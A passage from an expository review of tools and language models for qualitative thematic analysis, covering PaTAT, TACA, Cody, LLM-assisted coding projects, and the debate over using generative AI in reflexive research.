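To split a code, the researcher creates a new one and drags some of the old patterns to it. For example, they could give the pattern about money to "distrust of companies" and the pattern about dates to "memory of past mistreatment". The software would then retrain and suggest a new code for each affected comment. This saves a lot of relabeling, but it divides the comments by vocabulary. Unless the researcher noticed, the comment "In 2009 the company told everyone its drug was safe" would be coded as "memory of past mistreatment" because it mentions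 a date, even though it expresses distrust of a company.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues defend putting the user's learning first. In most labeling projects, the labels are the product, so it makes sense to build a tool around accuracy. In thematic analysis, people apply codes to find something out, and the codes change as they work. A highly accurate model that gives no reasons could finish the coding but teach the researcher little. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore accept a less accurate model if people can see what it has learned, correct it and get ideas from it. For the same reason, PaTAT lets users choose the order of items, whereas active learning shows the items that would help the model most. PaTAT's users most often looked first at the items that the model was most confident belonged to a code.

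The team compared the patterns with BERT, a neural language model, on restaurant and shop reviews and on hateful online comments to measure the loss of accuracy. The two did about equally well with fewer than about 50 to 100 training examples, and BERT did better with more. The team argues that the loss is small because most codes in qualitative research have few examples. However, both datasets had settled categories, so the comparison did not involve codes that change. The accuracy lost by using readable patterns has also probably grown since 2023, because current language models can label text from a written definition without examples.

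Readable patterns also have limits. The software had trouble capturing some codes, such as "atmosphere" and "discrimination", and sometimes found no pattern at all. In the comment about the three-month wait for a scan, a pattern could match the wait but would not capture the contrast with the calls about the jab, and the interpretation depends on that contrast.

Eight people with experience in qualitative research tried three versions of PaTAT for 30 minutes each: one with no suggestions, one with unexplained suggestions from BERT, and the full tool. With each version, they created their own codes for 100 new items. They then ranked the versions, and the table shows how many people ranked each one first.

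| | No suggestions | BERT | PaTAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to use | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gave the most control | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Most useful | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Best for learning about the data | 0 | 1 | 7 |

If the participants had ranked at random, the chance of seven or more of the eight choosing PaTAT for learning would be about 1 in 400. The preference is therefore probably real, but nobody tested what the participants had learned. They probably knew which version the team had built, and four of them used it last, when they were already familiar with the kind of material.

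PaTAT's F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.88 across participants. These scores measure agreement with each person's final codes, which included suggestions they had accepted. A high score could therefore mean that the model had learned how the person coded the data or that the person had adopted its suggested codes.

### TACA: a model's disagreement as a reason to look again

PaTAT works alongside the researcher from the start, whereas TACA, which Milana, Costanza and colleagues (2025) present in *Understanding Interaction with Machine Learning through a Thematic Analysis Coding Assistant*, is for people who have already coded their material. It trains a classifier on 80% of the coded sentences, tests it on the other 20%, and suggests themes for uncoded sentences. One screen lists the most frequent words under each theme. Users can drag a word to another theme, which relabels every sentence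 that contains it, and then retrain the model. Another screen shows where the model and the person disagreed.

The 20 participants had at least a year's experience with qualitative analysis and no training in machine learning. Five used data from their own research. The others first coded 21 restaurant reviews from *The Guardian*, about 25,000 words, into four to six themes of their own. All the participants used TACA for about 20 minutes and then gave an interview.

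The classifier's initial F1 score averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.85. Twelve people retrained it, seven of them only once. Five of the other eight changed some labels without retraining, and some of those five said they had forgotten to press the button. Milana and colleagues don't report F1 scores after retraining, so readers can't check whether the model improved, as most participants thought it had.

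Participants reconsidered their codes. One noticed words that fit a theme well and wondered why they had left out the sentences containing them. They remembered that the study had focused on a particular phase. They then realized that this focus had also shaped what people told them in interviews, and that the theme had other sides. Interpretive researchers want this kind of reflection. Others thought the suggestions could lead to new themes or better subthemes.

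But many participants also treated the model as an objective authority. One called it an external source that tells you whether you got something right or wrong. When the interviewer showed another participant sentences that only the model had placed under "privacy", the participant thought they might have missed them. The screen was meant to show the model's errors, but almost everyone used it to look for their own. When suggestions seemed wrong, people blamed unclear themes, too little coding or the ambiguity of the text, and none of them questioned the quality of the model.

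People had good reason to question the classifier. It represented each sentence as the average of its word vectors, ignoring word order, and the vectors came from Twitter data. Many of its disagreements with an experienced reader must have been plain mistakes. The team chose not to use a stronger model because it would have made too few errors for people to think about.

It is hard to say whether a changed code reflects insight or anchoring, even after interviewing participants. Their behavior suggests that deep revision was rare. On the screen that listed only their own coding, people moved 0.7 words on average and no individual sentences, compared with 2.0 words and 2.4 sentences on the screen for the model's suggestions. Across all screens, they moved about 60% of the words without opening the list of sentences behind them. Some didn't realize that moving a word also moved its sentences.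 A researcher who moves "waited" to another theme this way can recode dozens of comments without reading them.

The team suspects that the screen's wording, such as "false positive", encouraged people to think in terms of right and wrong. Neutral headings such as "only you chose this theme" and "only the model chose this theme" might help and would be easy to test.

People may also change their aims to suit the software. Amershi and colleagues mention students who trained the gesture program Wekinator and sometimes adjusted their goals to what it could do. A researcher could similarly drop the category "memory of past mistreatment" because the model keeps getting it wrong, and keep "distrust of companies" because the model predicts it easily.

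### Cody: writing down what a code requires

In *Cody* (Rietz and Maedche, 2021), the software proposes a rule when a user creates a code, and the user edits it. The rule consists of keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT. For "promotion not important", it might require a form of "promote", the word "not", and a form of "important" or "care". The software applies the rule to the whole document, including parts the user has already read. A classifier suggests passages that the rules miss.

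Eleven students with qualitative coding experience spent a week on the same interviews about higher education, using a codebook they could extend. Six used Cody and five used MAXQDA, a standard commercial program. Both groups took a little over five hours on average.

Writing rules made people think about their definitions. One person said it made them ask what a passage must contain to fit the code. The same person described a rule that suddenly produced 120 suggestions and, after a change, only one. A vague rule brings up a page of passages that don't belong, which exposes a problem that can go unnoticed for weeks in a codebook definition.

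The vaccination researcher would probably find a usable rule for "distrust of companies" in a few minutes. A rule for past mistreatment could include "waited", "ignored" and "last time", but it would miss "Same as last March, then". The researcher could learn from this failure that the code depends on context, but it would do harm if they instead narrowed the code until the rule worked. Rietz and Maedche's participants thought rules suited structured interviews and existing codebooks best, and worked poorly when meaning depended on context.

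Agreement between coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 with Cody and 0.085 with MAXQDA, both far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Cody's users may have coded more carefully, but Rietz and Maedche suggest the difference could also come from how much text people marked at a time. Cody's suggestions covered whole sentences, and its users tended to code whole sentences too, while MAXQDA's users marked anything from one word to several paragraphs. People who mark the same units will agree more often even if they understand the text no better.

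Cody also showed explanations for its suggestions, such as the words that had triggered them. Participants said they wanted explanations but rarely looked at them. In both this study and PaTAT's, people found the patterns or rules useful when they were working on them, so this finding need not conflict with the enthusiasm for PaTAT's patterns. A busy person has little reason to stop and read an explanation that only accompanies a plausible suggestion.

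### Learning in both directions

PaTAT, TACA and Cody each support one person who is trying to understand a fixed set of texts. The health office has a longer-term problem because new comments arrive every week. If a newspaper reports on the vaccine contract, people will start to express distrust of companies in words that weren't in the classifier's training data. The staff then have to update their own understanding as well as the model.

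In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, Te'eni, Zagalsky and colleagues (2023) argue that keeping people involved can counter a model's bias and its decline over time, while the people keep learning from what the model finds. In *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, Schwartz, Te'eni and Yahav base the process on how two people learn together, and draw on Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts in pairs. A study partner is expected to object, which is a more demanding role than that of the oracle in active learning.

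The group built a system called Fusion for this purpose, and *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* evaluates it in two case studies of text classification in cybersecurity. Bar-Ilan University's list of the group's publications includes a later application, which searched for terrorist influencers on the darknet. *What It Takes to Control AI by Design* distinguishes a stable mode of operation from an adaptive one, in which people revise their knowledge and the model is updated, and argues that people can keep control only if they keep learning. For the office, the stable mode could be the weekly flagging of comments, and the adaptive mode could be a regular session in which staff review surprising comments and revise the labels.

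This approach still produces a classification, so it suits the office better than the researcher. *A hybrid mixed methods design of qualitative enhancement and reciprocal feedback loop*, by Silverman, Te'eni and colleagues, comes closer to interpretive research. Its design has a qualitative phase, then automated classification, then feedback in both directions, and it aims to improve people's sense-making as well as the quality of the conclusions. The vaccination researcher could read 200 comments, have a model apply the two new codes to all 5,000, and then use the results to question the codes. TACA follows a similar order on a small scale, and its participants' deference shows what could go wrong in the feedback phase, since a person who always gives way contributes nothing to it.

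### How to test whether understanding improved

Interviews with 20 people can establish that something happens. If several experienced analysts treat a weak classifier as an authority, designers need to account for that, however many others do the same. Interviews also show how people changed their minds, as when one participant traced a gap in the coding back to the focus of the study. But people are poor judges of how much they have understood. The New York crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt they understood the community better, while their labels moved toward the model's.

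None of the three studies of these tools included a group that only reread its material, and rereading alone might prompt the same second thoughts. TACA's participants, for example, might have questioned their codes just as much after rereading their own transcripts for 20 minutes without the software.

A stronger test would give researchers the same comments and amount of time, and randomly assign them to reread unaided, use the model, or use a version of it that makes some deliberately bad suggestions. If people revise their codes as readily after bad suggestions as after good ones, they are deferring to the software. The researchers would write down a reason for every change, and readers who don't know which group they were in would judge whether the comments support it.

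The test also needs a measure of understanding that does not depend on the codes. The health office could ask 50 commenters for a short interview. Researchers in each group would first predict, from the comment alone, whom the person distrusts, since when, and what might change their mind. The interviews would show whose predictions were more accurate. Interpretation involves more than prediction, and a person may not know or say why they distrust somebody, so judges should also compare the researchers' written accounts without knowing how they were produced. Where the judges disagree, the report on the test should include their reasons.

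Such a test would be hard to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 64 people in each, and few projects can recruit 128 trained analysts. An easier first step would be to analyze the logs that tools like TACA already keep, to see how often people revise their own codes, in which direction, and whether they open the text before doing so.

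## Dividing interpretive work between researchers and language models

PaTAT and TACA could only suggest codes that a person had already used, but a language model can start without any. It can propose codes from all 5,000 vaccination comments, merge overlapping ones, apply the resulting list to every comment, and draft an account of why people mistrust the campaign. The university researcher has to decide which of these stages to hand over and how to check the results.

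### Who did what in three projects

Three 2026 projects divided interpretive work between researchers and language models in different ways. Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, studied diabetes care at 12 American health centers. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, built a codebook of what school staff ask an AI assistant to do. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, three researchers used a customized GPT tool to code interviews about teacher hiring and training in Ghana.

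| Stage | Health centers | School staff's requests | Interviews from Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Researchers did the interviews and read some transcripts in full | Model processed 21,147 short exchanges, researchers read samples | Each researcher read one transcript, with summaries from the model |
| Proposing codes | Researchers | Model | Model |
| Merging codes | Not needed, as researchers fixed 19 codes in advance | Model suggested mergers, researchers decided | Model grouped the codes, researchers revised the groups |
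| Applying codes | Model | Model, then three people on new messages | Model, while proposing them |
| Interpreting | Researchers | Researchers defined the categories and did not aim for a theory | Researchers, starting from the model's drafts |

The health-center team had nine months to use 167 interviews, totaling about 1.3 million words, to revise a diabetes care program. They first gave GPT-4o a whole interview and the definition of a code, such as "team-based care", but the answers were vague and missed relevant passages. So they split the 19 codes into 177 narrower questions. For each question, software searched the transcripts for passages with a similar meaning, and GPT-4o summarized them in three to five points, each with a quotation. A script then checked that the quotations appeared in the transcripts.

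The answers tended to stick to any examples given in a question, and they covered what a center did well more fully than what it struggled with. The team therefore repeated the questions that had examples, this time without them, and added questions about barriers, much as interpretive researchers look for negative cases.

Before using the method on everything, the team compared it with a researcher's own coding of six interviews for four codes. They did not calculate agreement, which they thought couldn't show whether the two analyses had the same depth. They accepted the method because its results differed from the researcher's about as much as they would expect two researchers' results to differ. This standard suits interpretive work because it doesn't assume a single correct coding. But the team judged the similarity by discussion, and did not report how much two of its own researchers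 differ when neither uses a model.

The standard also covers only the size of the difference, not its direction. The researcher's points were more about how people treated one another, and the model's more about structures and procedures. Two colleagues might also differ in this way, but another two would probably differ in some other way. A hundred studies that used the same model might all give too little attention to relationships.

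GPT-4o also often presented one person's remark as the practice of a whole center, because the search had given it only fragments of the interviews. When a topic didn't apply to a center, the search still returned loosely related passages, and the model summarized them as if they were relevant. A researcher would have noted why the topic was missing. The team had lowered the minimum similarity score for passages from 0.4 to 0.3 because some questions had returned nothing, and this probably made the irrelevant summaries more common.

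The researchers used the output mostly as an index to the transcripts. It had about 30 points for each code at each center, or about 6,800 in all, and they often followed the quotations back to their source. For example, they had expected that centers struggled to keep staff after the pandemic. The output supported this for all 12 centers, and the researchers added measures for staff well-being to the program.

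Ronaghi and colleagues estimate that coding everything by hand would have taken 93 working weeks, extrapolating from one researcher who spent 20 hours on three transcripts and four codes. The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of codes, and they don't report how long the work took with the model. They did time a smaller task, summarizing practices across centers, in which one researcher was 30% faster with the model's drafts and another was 55% faster. But the drafts were too general for the centers to act on. For example, the model's draft attributed differences in the use of remote appointments to preferences and comfort with technology, while the researcher's version described a center where medical assistants ran a clinic for the tests that patients have to attend in person.

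Liu and colleagues gave the model more of the early work. They cut conversations with the AI assistant into units of a request, an answer and a follow-up, and had Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, describe each request. After reading the results of a trial with 256 units, they ran the model on 9,352 more and checked 1,000 of the new descriptions. The model then suggested which labels meant the same thing, and the researchers decided which to merge. For instance, they merged "create quiz" with "generate formative assessment" but kept "inquiry-based learning" apart from "project-based learning". A newer model applied the draft codebook to another 11,539 units, with "Other" as an option, and the researchers read every unit coded "Other" to look for missing codes.

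The initial codebook had 67 items. Three people with a background in education then applied it to 2,560 new messages and added five codes, for culturally responsive teaching, foreign languages, classroom management, school events and district finance, bringing the total to 72.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people found gaps that remained after the model had processed eight times as much material. The comparison isn't clean, because the people read newer messages and educators' use of the assistant had changed. Some gaps may also have arisen when the researchers merged labels. For example, Liu and colleagues quote a request for culturally relevant activities for a class of mostly Spanish speakers, and the model's description included those activities. The model had therefore captured at least one case of culturally responsive teaching, but the idea may have been lost in merging, so researchers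 who let a model propose codes should keep the unmerged list.

The three people who used the finished codebook agreed only moderately. Because a message could have several codes, Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that two people both chose divided by the number that either chose. If one person labels a request "planning" and "assessment" and another labels it only "planning", the similarity is 1/2. The average was 0.52 on the 289 messages that all three coded. Only one person coded each remaining message, so the published counts partly depend on who coded which message.

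The researchers with the interviews from Ghana recorded 38 edits and comments on the model's codes for three transcripts: 18 rewordings, 12 comments, 5 additions, and 3 deletions or changes of category. They found codes in the interviewee's own words the most reliable, and mostly rewrote those in the model's own words. When the model explained a remark about extra work in terms of "time and effort", one researcher changed this to "emotional labor and professional strain". The researcher had taught in similar settings, so this may be the better reading, but the remark doesn't mention emotion. The new wording needs support from elsewhere in the interview as much as the model's would.

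Another researcher asked the tool whether its codes covered the whole transcript, and it listed the passages without codes. A model can miss the same passage in this check that it missed while coding, so a simple script that marks every uncoded paragraph would be more reliable.

### Applying a codebook and creating one

Language models are better at applying codes than at developing them. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, compared ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a coding program built on a language model with human analysts, using the transcript of one focus group. They scored how well each applied a 10-code codebook against codes that experts had agreed on, and rated how close the themes each developed from scratch were to the experts' themes. Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation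 Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, report that the models did no worse than people with the codebook, but were more variable at developing themes, where tone and context matter.

How the output is judged may explain part of the difference. With a fixed codebook, people can say fairly clearly whether a label is right. A set of themes is one reading of a discussion, even if several experts agree on it, and a good theme that the experts hadn't thought of would probably get a low rating.

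The models in Hill and colleagues' study invented only 1.2% of the passages they quoted, but the error rate rose to 12.4% when the researchers also counted partial matches and remarks by the person leading the group. A script like the health-center team's would catch an invented quotation but not a genuine one from the wrong speaker. The vaccination comments pose a similar problem. If someone wrote, "My sister says they get paid per jab. Nonsense," a model could quote the first sentence word for word as evidence of the writer's mistrust, even though the writer rejects the claim.

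Beck, Cucinella and colleagues limited their use of a language model to a narrow task. In their workshop, five stroke survivors helped design devices such as a one-handed nail clipper. The team had GPT-5.5 list the considerations behind each group's design, with a quotation for each. Two researchers first made their own lists for two of the five groups without seeing the model's. The researchers' and model's lists largely overlapped but differed in emphasis, so the team relied on the model for the other three groups and checked every quotation. For the thematic analysis, the team put sticky notes next to the groups' worksheets on a wall and developed the themes by discussion.

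Results for older models vary a lot, even on similar tasks. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a rapid review, cites a study in which experts judged 85% of ChatGPT-4's coding of maternity-care interviews to be accurate, and coding time fell by 81%. In another study it covers, ChatGPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview became less accurate and less complete as documents got longer. Current models would probably do better on long documents.

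A small overall error rate can still distort a comparison if the errors fall mainly on one group. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ashwin and others showing that analysis with language models can introduce systematic bias into later claims. Suppose 1,000 vaccination comments come from native speakers and 1,000 from people writing in a second language, and 200 in each group express mistrust. The model finds 180 of the 200 in the first group but only 120 in the second, because it handles unusual phrasing less well, and it wrongly flags 20 comments in each. Its F1 score over all the comments is 0.81, which looks respectable. But it flags 20% of the native speakers' comments and 14% of the others', so a researcher would conclude that second-language writers are more trusting, although the true rate of mistrust is 20% in both groups.

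Collecting more comments would not help, because the model would keep missing the same kind. The office could correct the shares with a random sample that staff label without the model's help, but it would need a separate sample for each group. The researcher may also miss a form of mistrust that appears only in the 80 missing comments.

### Two attempts at the same interviews

When a model does a complete thematic analysis, the results depend heavily on how people set it up. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* reports that Microsoft's Copilot could not do a thematic analysis when given five published collections of interviews. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, then repeated the work on one of the collections, in which 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners talked about parenting.

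The Copilot test used a single prompt that asked for every phase of the analysis on all the material at once. This produced eight themes, all about the parents. Seven of the eight quotations in the output did not exist in the interviews, and Copilot had altered the other. De Paoli instead had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes by comparing interviews in pairs, and only then propose themes. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners.

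De Paoli found counterparts for nine of 11 themes from the original study. A tenth, the impact of trauma, appeared when GPT-4o coded both groups together. This was clearly better than the Copilot result, though De Paoli had changed the model as well as the procedure. Some of the matches are loose, such as "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges", and De Paoli made them alone, from the themes' titles and descriptions. De Paoli also asked for about as many subthemes as the original study had, a number that somebody with new interviews would not know.

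Many of the model's themes are what Braun and Clarke would call topic summaries. One original theme, "Accessible not just available", is a claim about what makes support useful, and a reader could dispute it with other interviews. The corresponding theme in the model's list for parents, "Support Systems and Community", would fit almost any study of parents under strain. A prompt that asked for disputable claims might have produced sharper themes, but someone would still have to judge whether the interviews supported them.

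### Whether to delegate at all

Some researchers object to using a model for interpretive research even if it does the work well. Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and colleagues (2025) wrote the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They hold that reflexive thematic analysis requires a subjective researcher who works from a particular position and reflects on it, so generative AI doesn't fit the method. Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter, summarizes its three grounds in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*: generative AI can't make meaning, people should do qualitative research, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content.

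The title and abstract limit the rejection to reflexive research, where it covers every phase of the analysis. De Paoli thinks the authors go further, because they also write that qualitative research in general should remain a human practice.

Several replies accept some of the worries but not the ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and the environment, but would distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that complete rejection could stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative research. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* adds that "generative AI" covers many models, including ones researchers can configure and run on their own computers, so it is not one method.

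Boudourides (2026) argues in *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis* that language models may code, draft notes and point out anomalies, but only as collaborators, and that the researcher has to make the interpretive judgments. Boudourides would keep this division even if a future model interpreted text as well as a person, because a researcher can't delegate authority over the interpretation or accountability for it.

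### Which objections better models would answer

Boudourides separates claims about what current models can do, which may soon be out of date, from commitments about what qualitative research requires. This distinction helps sort the objections. Better models can reduce invented quotations, lost context and vague themes, so a ban based on those faults would become harder to justify as models improve.

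Boudourides expects one fault of language models to persist however good they become. Because they are trained to predict likely text, they favor the majority's reading. They might, for example, reduce what a marginalized group understands as "protective solidarity" to ordinary friendship. Researchers could test Boudourides's prediction by collecting comments whose writers have explained an unusual meaning in an interview, then checking whether newer models still choose the common meaning.

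The claim that a model can't make meaning is harder to test. If it is about what understanding is, no result from analysing a transcript bears on it. De Paoli suggests setting the question aside, as Alan Turing did with whether machines can think, and asking whether a system's analysis comes close enough to a person's. But two reflexive researchers can write different accounts that are equally good, so resembling one of them proves little. It would be fairer to ask readers whether the evidence supports an account, without telling them how much of the account came from a model. A good result would still not persuade someone who thinks a researcher's own reflection is part of the method.

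A researcher can examine how their own past affects their reading. A model has no such past, although its training can slant its output in ways that nobody has examined. This is a good reason for a person to do the interpreting, even if models improve. But it isn't a reason against asking a model to find every comment that mentions both a long wait and a phone call.

Rejecting that use too requires the further claim that searching and coding already involve interpretation, so that no phase is merely mechanical. There is evidence for this claim. Suggested codes influence what people notice afterwards, and Ronaghi and colleagues took care to keep researchers reading transcripts, since they might otherwise lose touch with the material. Better models could make this problem worse, because plausible suggestions are harder to resist. But the evidence is strongest for suggestions that people see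 before forming their own view, so it supports a rule about when to use a model more strongly than a ban in all phases.

Accountability also limits how much unread material an interpretation can rest on, however good the model is. Professors already put their names to analyses that research assistants did much of the work on, but they can ask an assistant why they dropped a code or what an interviewee's tone was like, and the assistant is also answerable for the work. A model can give a reason when asked, but that reason may have had nothing to do with its output. A researcher can read all 30 comments behind a theme and defend the interpretation as their own, but if the theme rests on a model's summary of 3,000, they are accountable in name and can't say much about why it is right. For a count, though, checking a random sample may be enough.

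The objection that a model harms the environment or relies on badly paid workers has little to do with how well it codes data. Using less energy or paying workers better would answer this objection, and running a small model on the researcher's own computer might reduce the harm. A more capable model could increase the harm by attracting more use.

Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, replies that refusing to use AI also harms people, because many of their accounts will go unread. In one of Goh's examples, a team used AI on 371 transcripts of classroom discussions that would otherwise have taken two assistants most of an academic year. The AI classified a pupil's personal anecdote, which the researchers had dismissed, as evidence for an argument, and this made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can prompt reflection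 without being able to reflect itself.

Goh runs a company that sells AI software for qualitative research, and relies heavily on the 96% agreement between the AI and expert analysts in that study. Reflexive analysis doesn't use agreement as a standard of quality, so the example doesn't refute a letter about reflexive research. The anecdote is better evidence because it shows a disagreement that improved the researchers' thinking. Some of TACA's users also rethought their codes because of the model, but many treated its errors as their own.

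Goh's worry about unread accounts is serious if the only alternative to using a model is to read nothing. But the vaccination researcher can also read 200 comments closely, some of them chosen at random, and make no claim about the other 4,800. Whether this is better than using a model depends on whether the sample would leave out rare accounts, and a model that favors common readings may leave them out too.

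### What researchers want from these tools

In interviews, researchers mostly ask for control over the analysis. Ronaghi and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Jiang and others and by Feuston and Brubaker, to support using AI for specific tasks while researchers keep control of the interpretation. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, report that analysts in Feuston and Brubaker's study resisted structure from an AI system early in their work but welcomed it later to check what they had done. Liu and colleagues cite later interviews in which researchers were divided and often ambivalent about where a model belongs.

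The preference for late help agrees with experiments by Kuang and others on usability testing, in which people watch recordings of users and note the users' difficulties. Suggestions shown before people did their own analysis led to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an idea one already has. Suggestions shown afterwards helped people check their work and increased their trust.

Wang and Kuang propose letting a team set where a model may intervene and change this as the work goes on. A senior researcher might switch the model off during first coding, so that junior members have to read the transcripts, and switch it on when the codebook becomes hard to manage. Wang and Kuang also want every code, theme or summary from a model to link to the quotations behind it. If a model merged "distrust of companies" with "memory of past mistreatment", the team could open the linked comments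 and see that some are about patents and others about a relative's ward.

Linked quotations show what a theme includes, but not what it leaves out, so a team also needs to see the passages that no theme covers and read some of them. Boudourides recommends saving both the model's unedited output and the corrected version, along with the exact model used, the prompts, the settings and the date. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the run, but other people can still use the saved output to see what the researcher changed.

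Wang and Kuang propose recording disagreement because teams tend to agree quickly once an AI system has produced a tidy set of themes, and a junior researcher may not want to contradict a senior one. They suggest that the software should routinely show outliers and alternative readings, so that nobody has to take the social risk of being the first to object. They acknowledge that if the software picks which disagreements a team discusses, it is already shaping the interpretation.

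The vaccination team could reduce this risk by having each member write a short reading of the same 50 comments before anyone opens the model's output. The team could then add the model's readings to its own. For each comment, the team would record which reading it adopted and why, and keep the others in case a later comment supports one of them.
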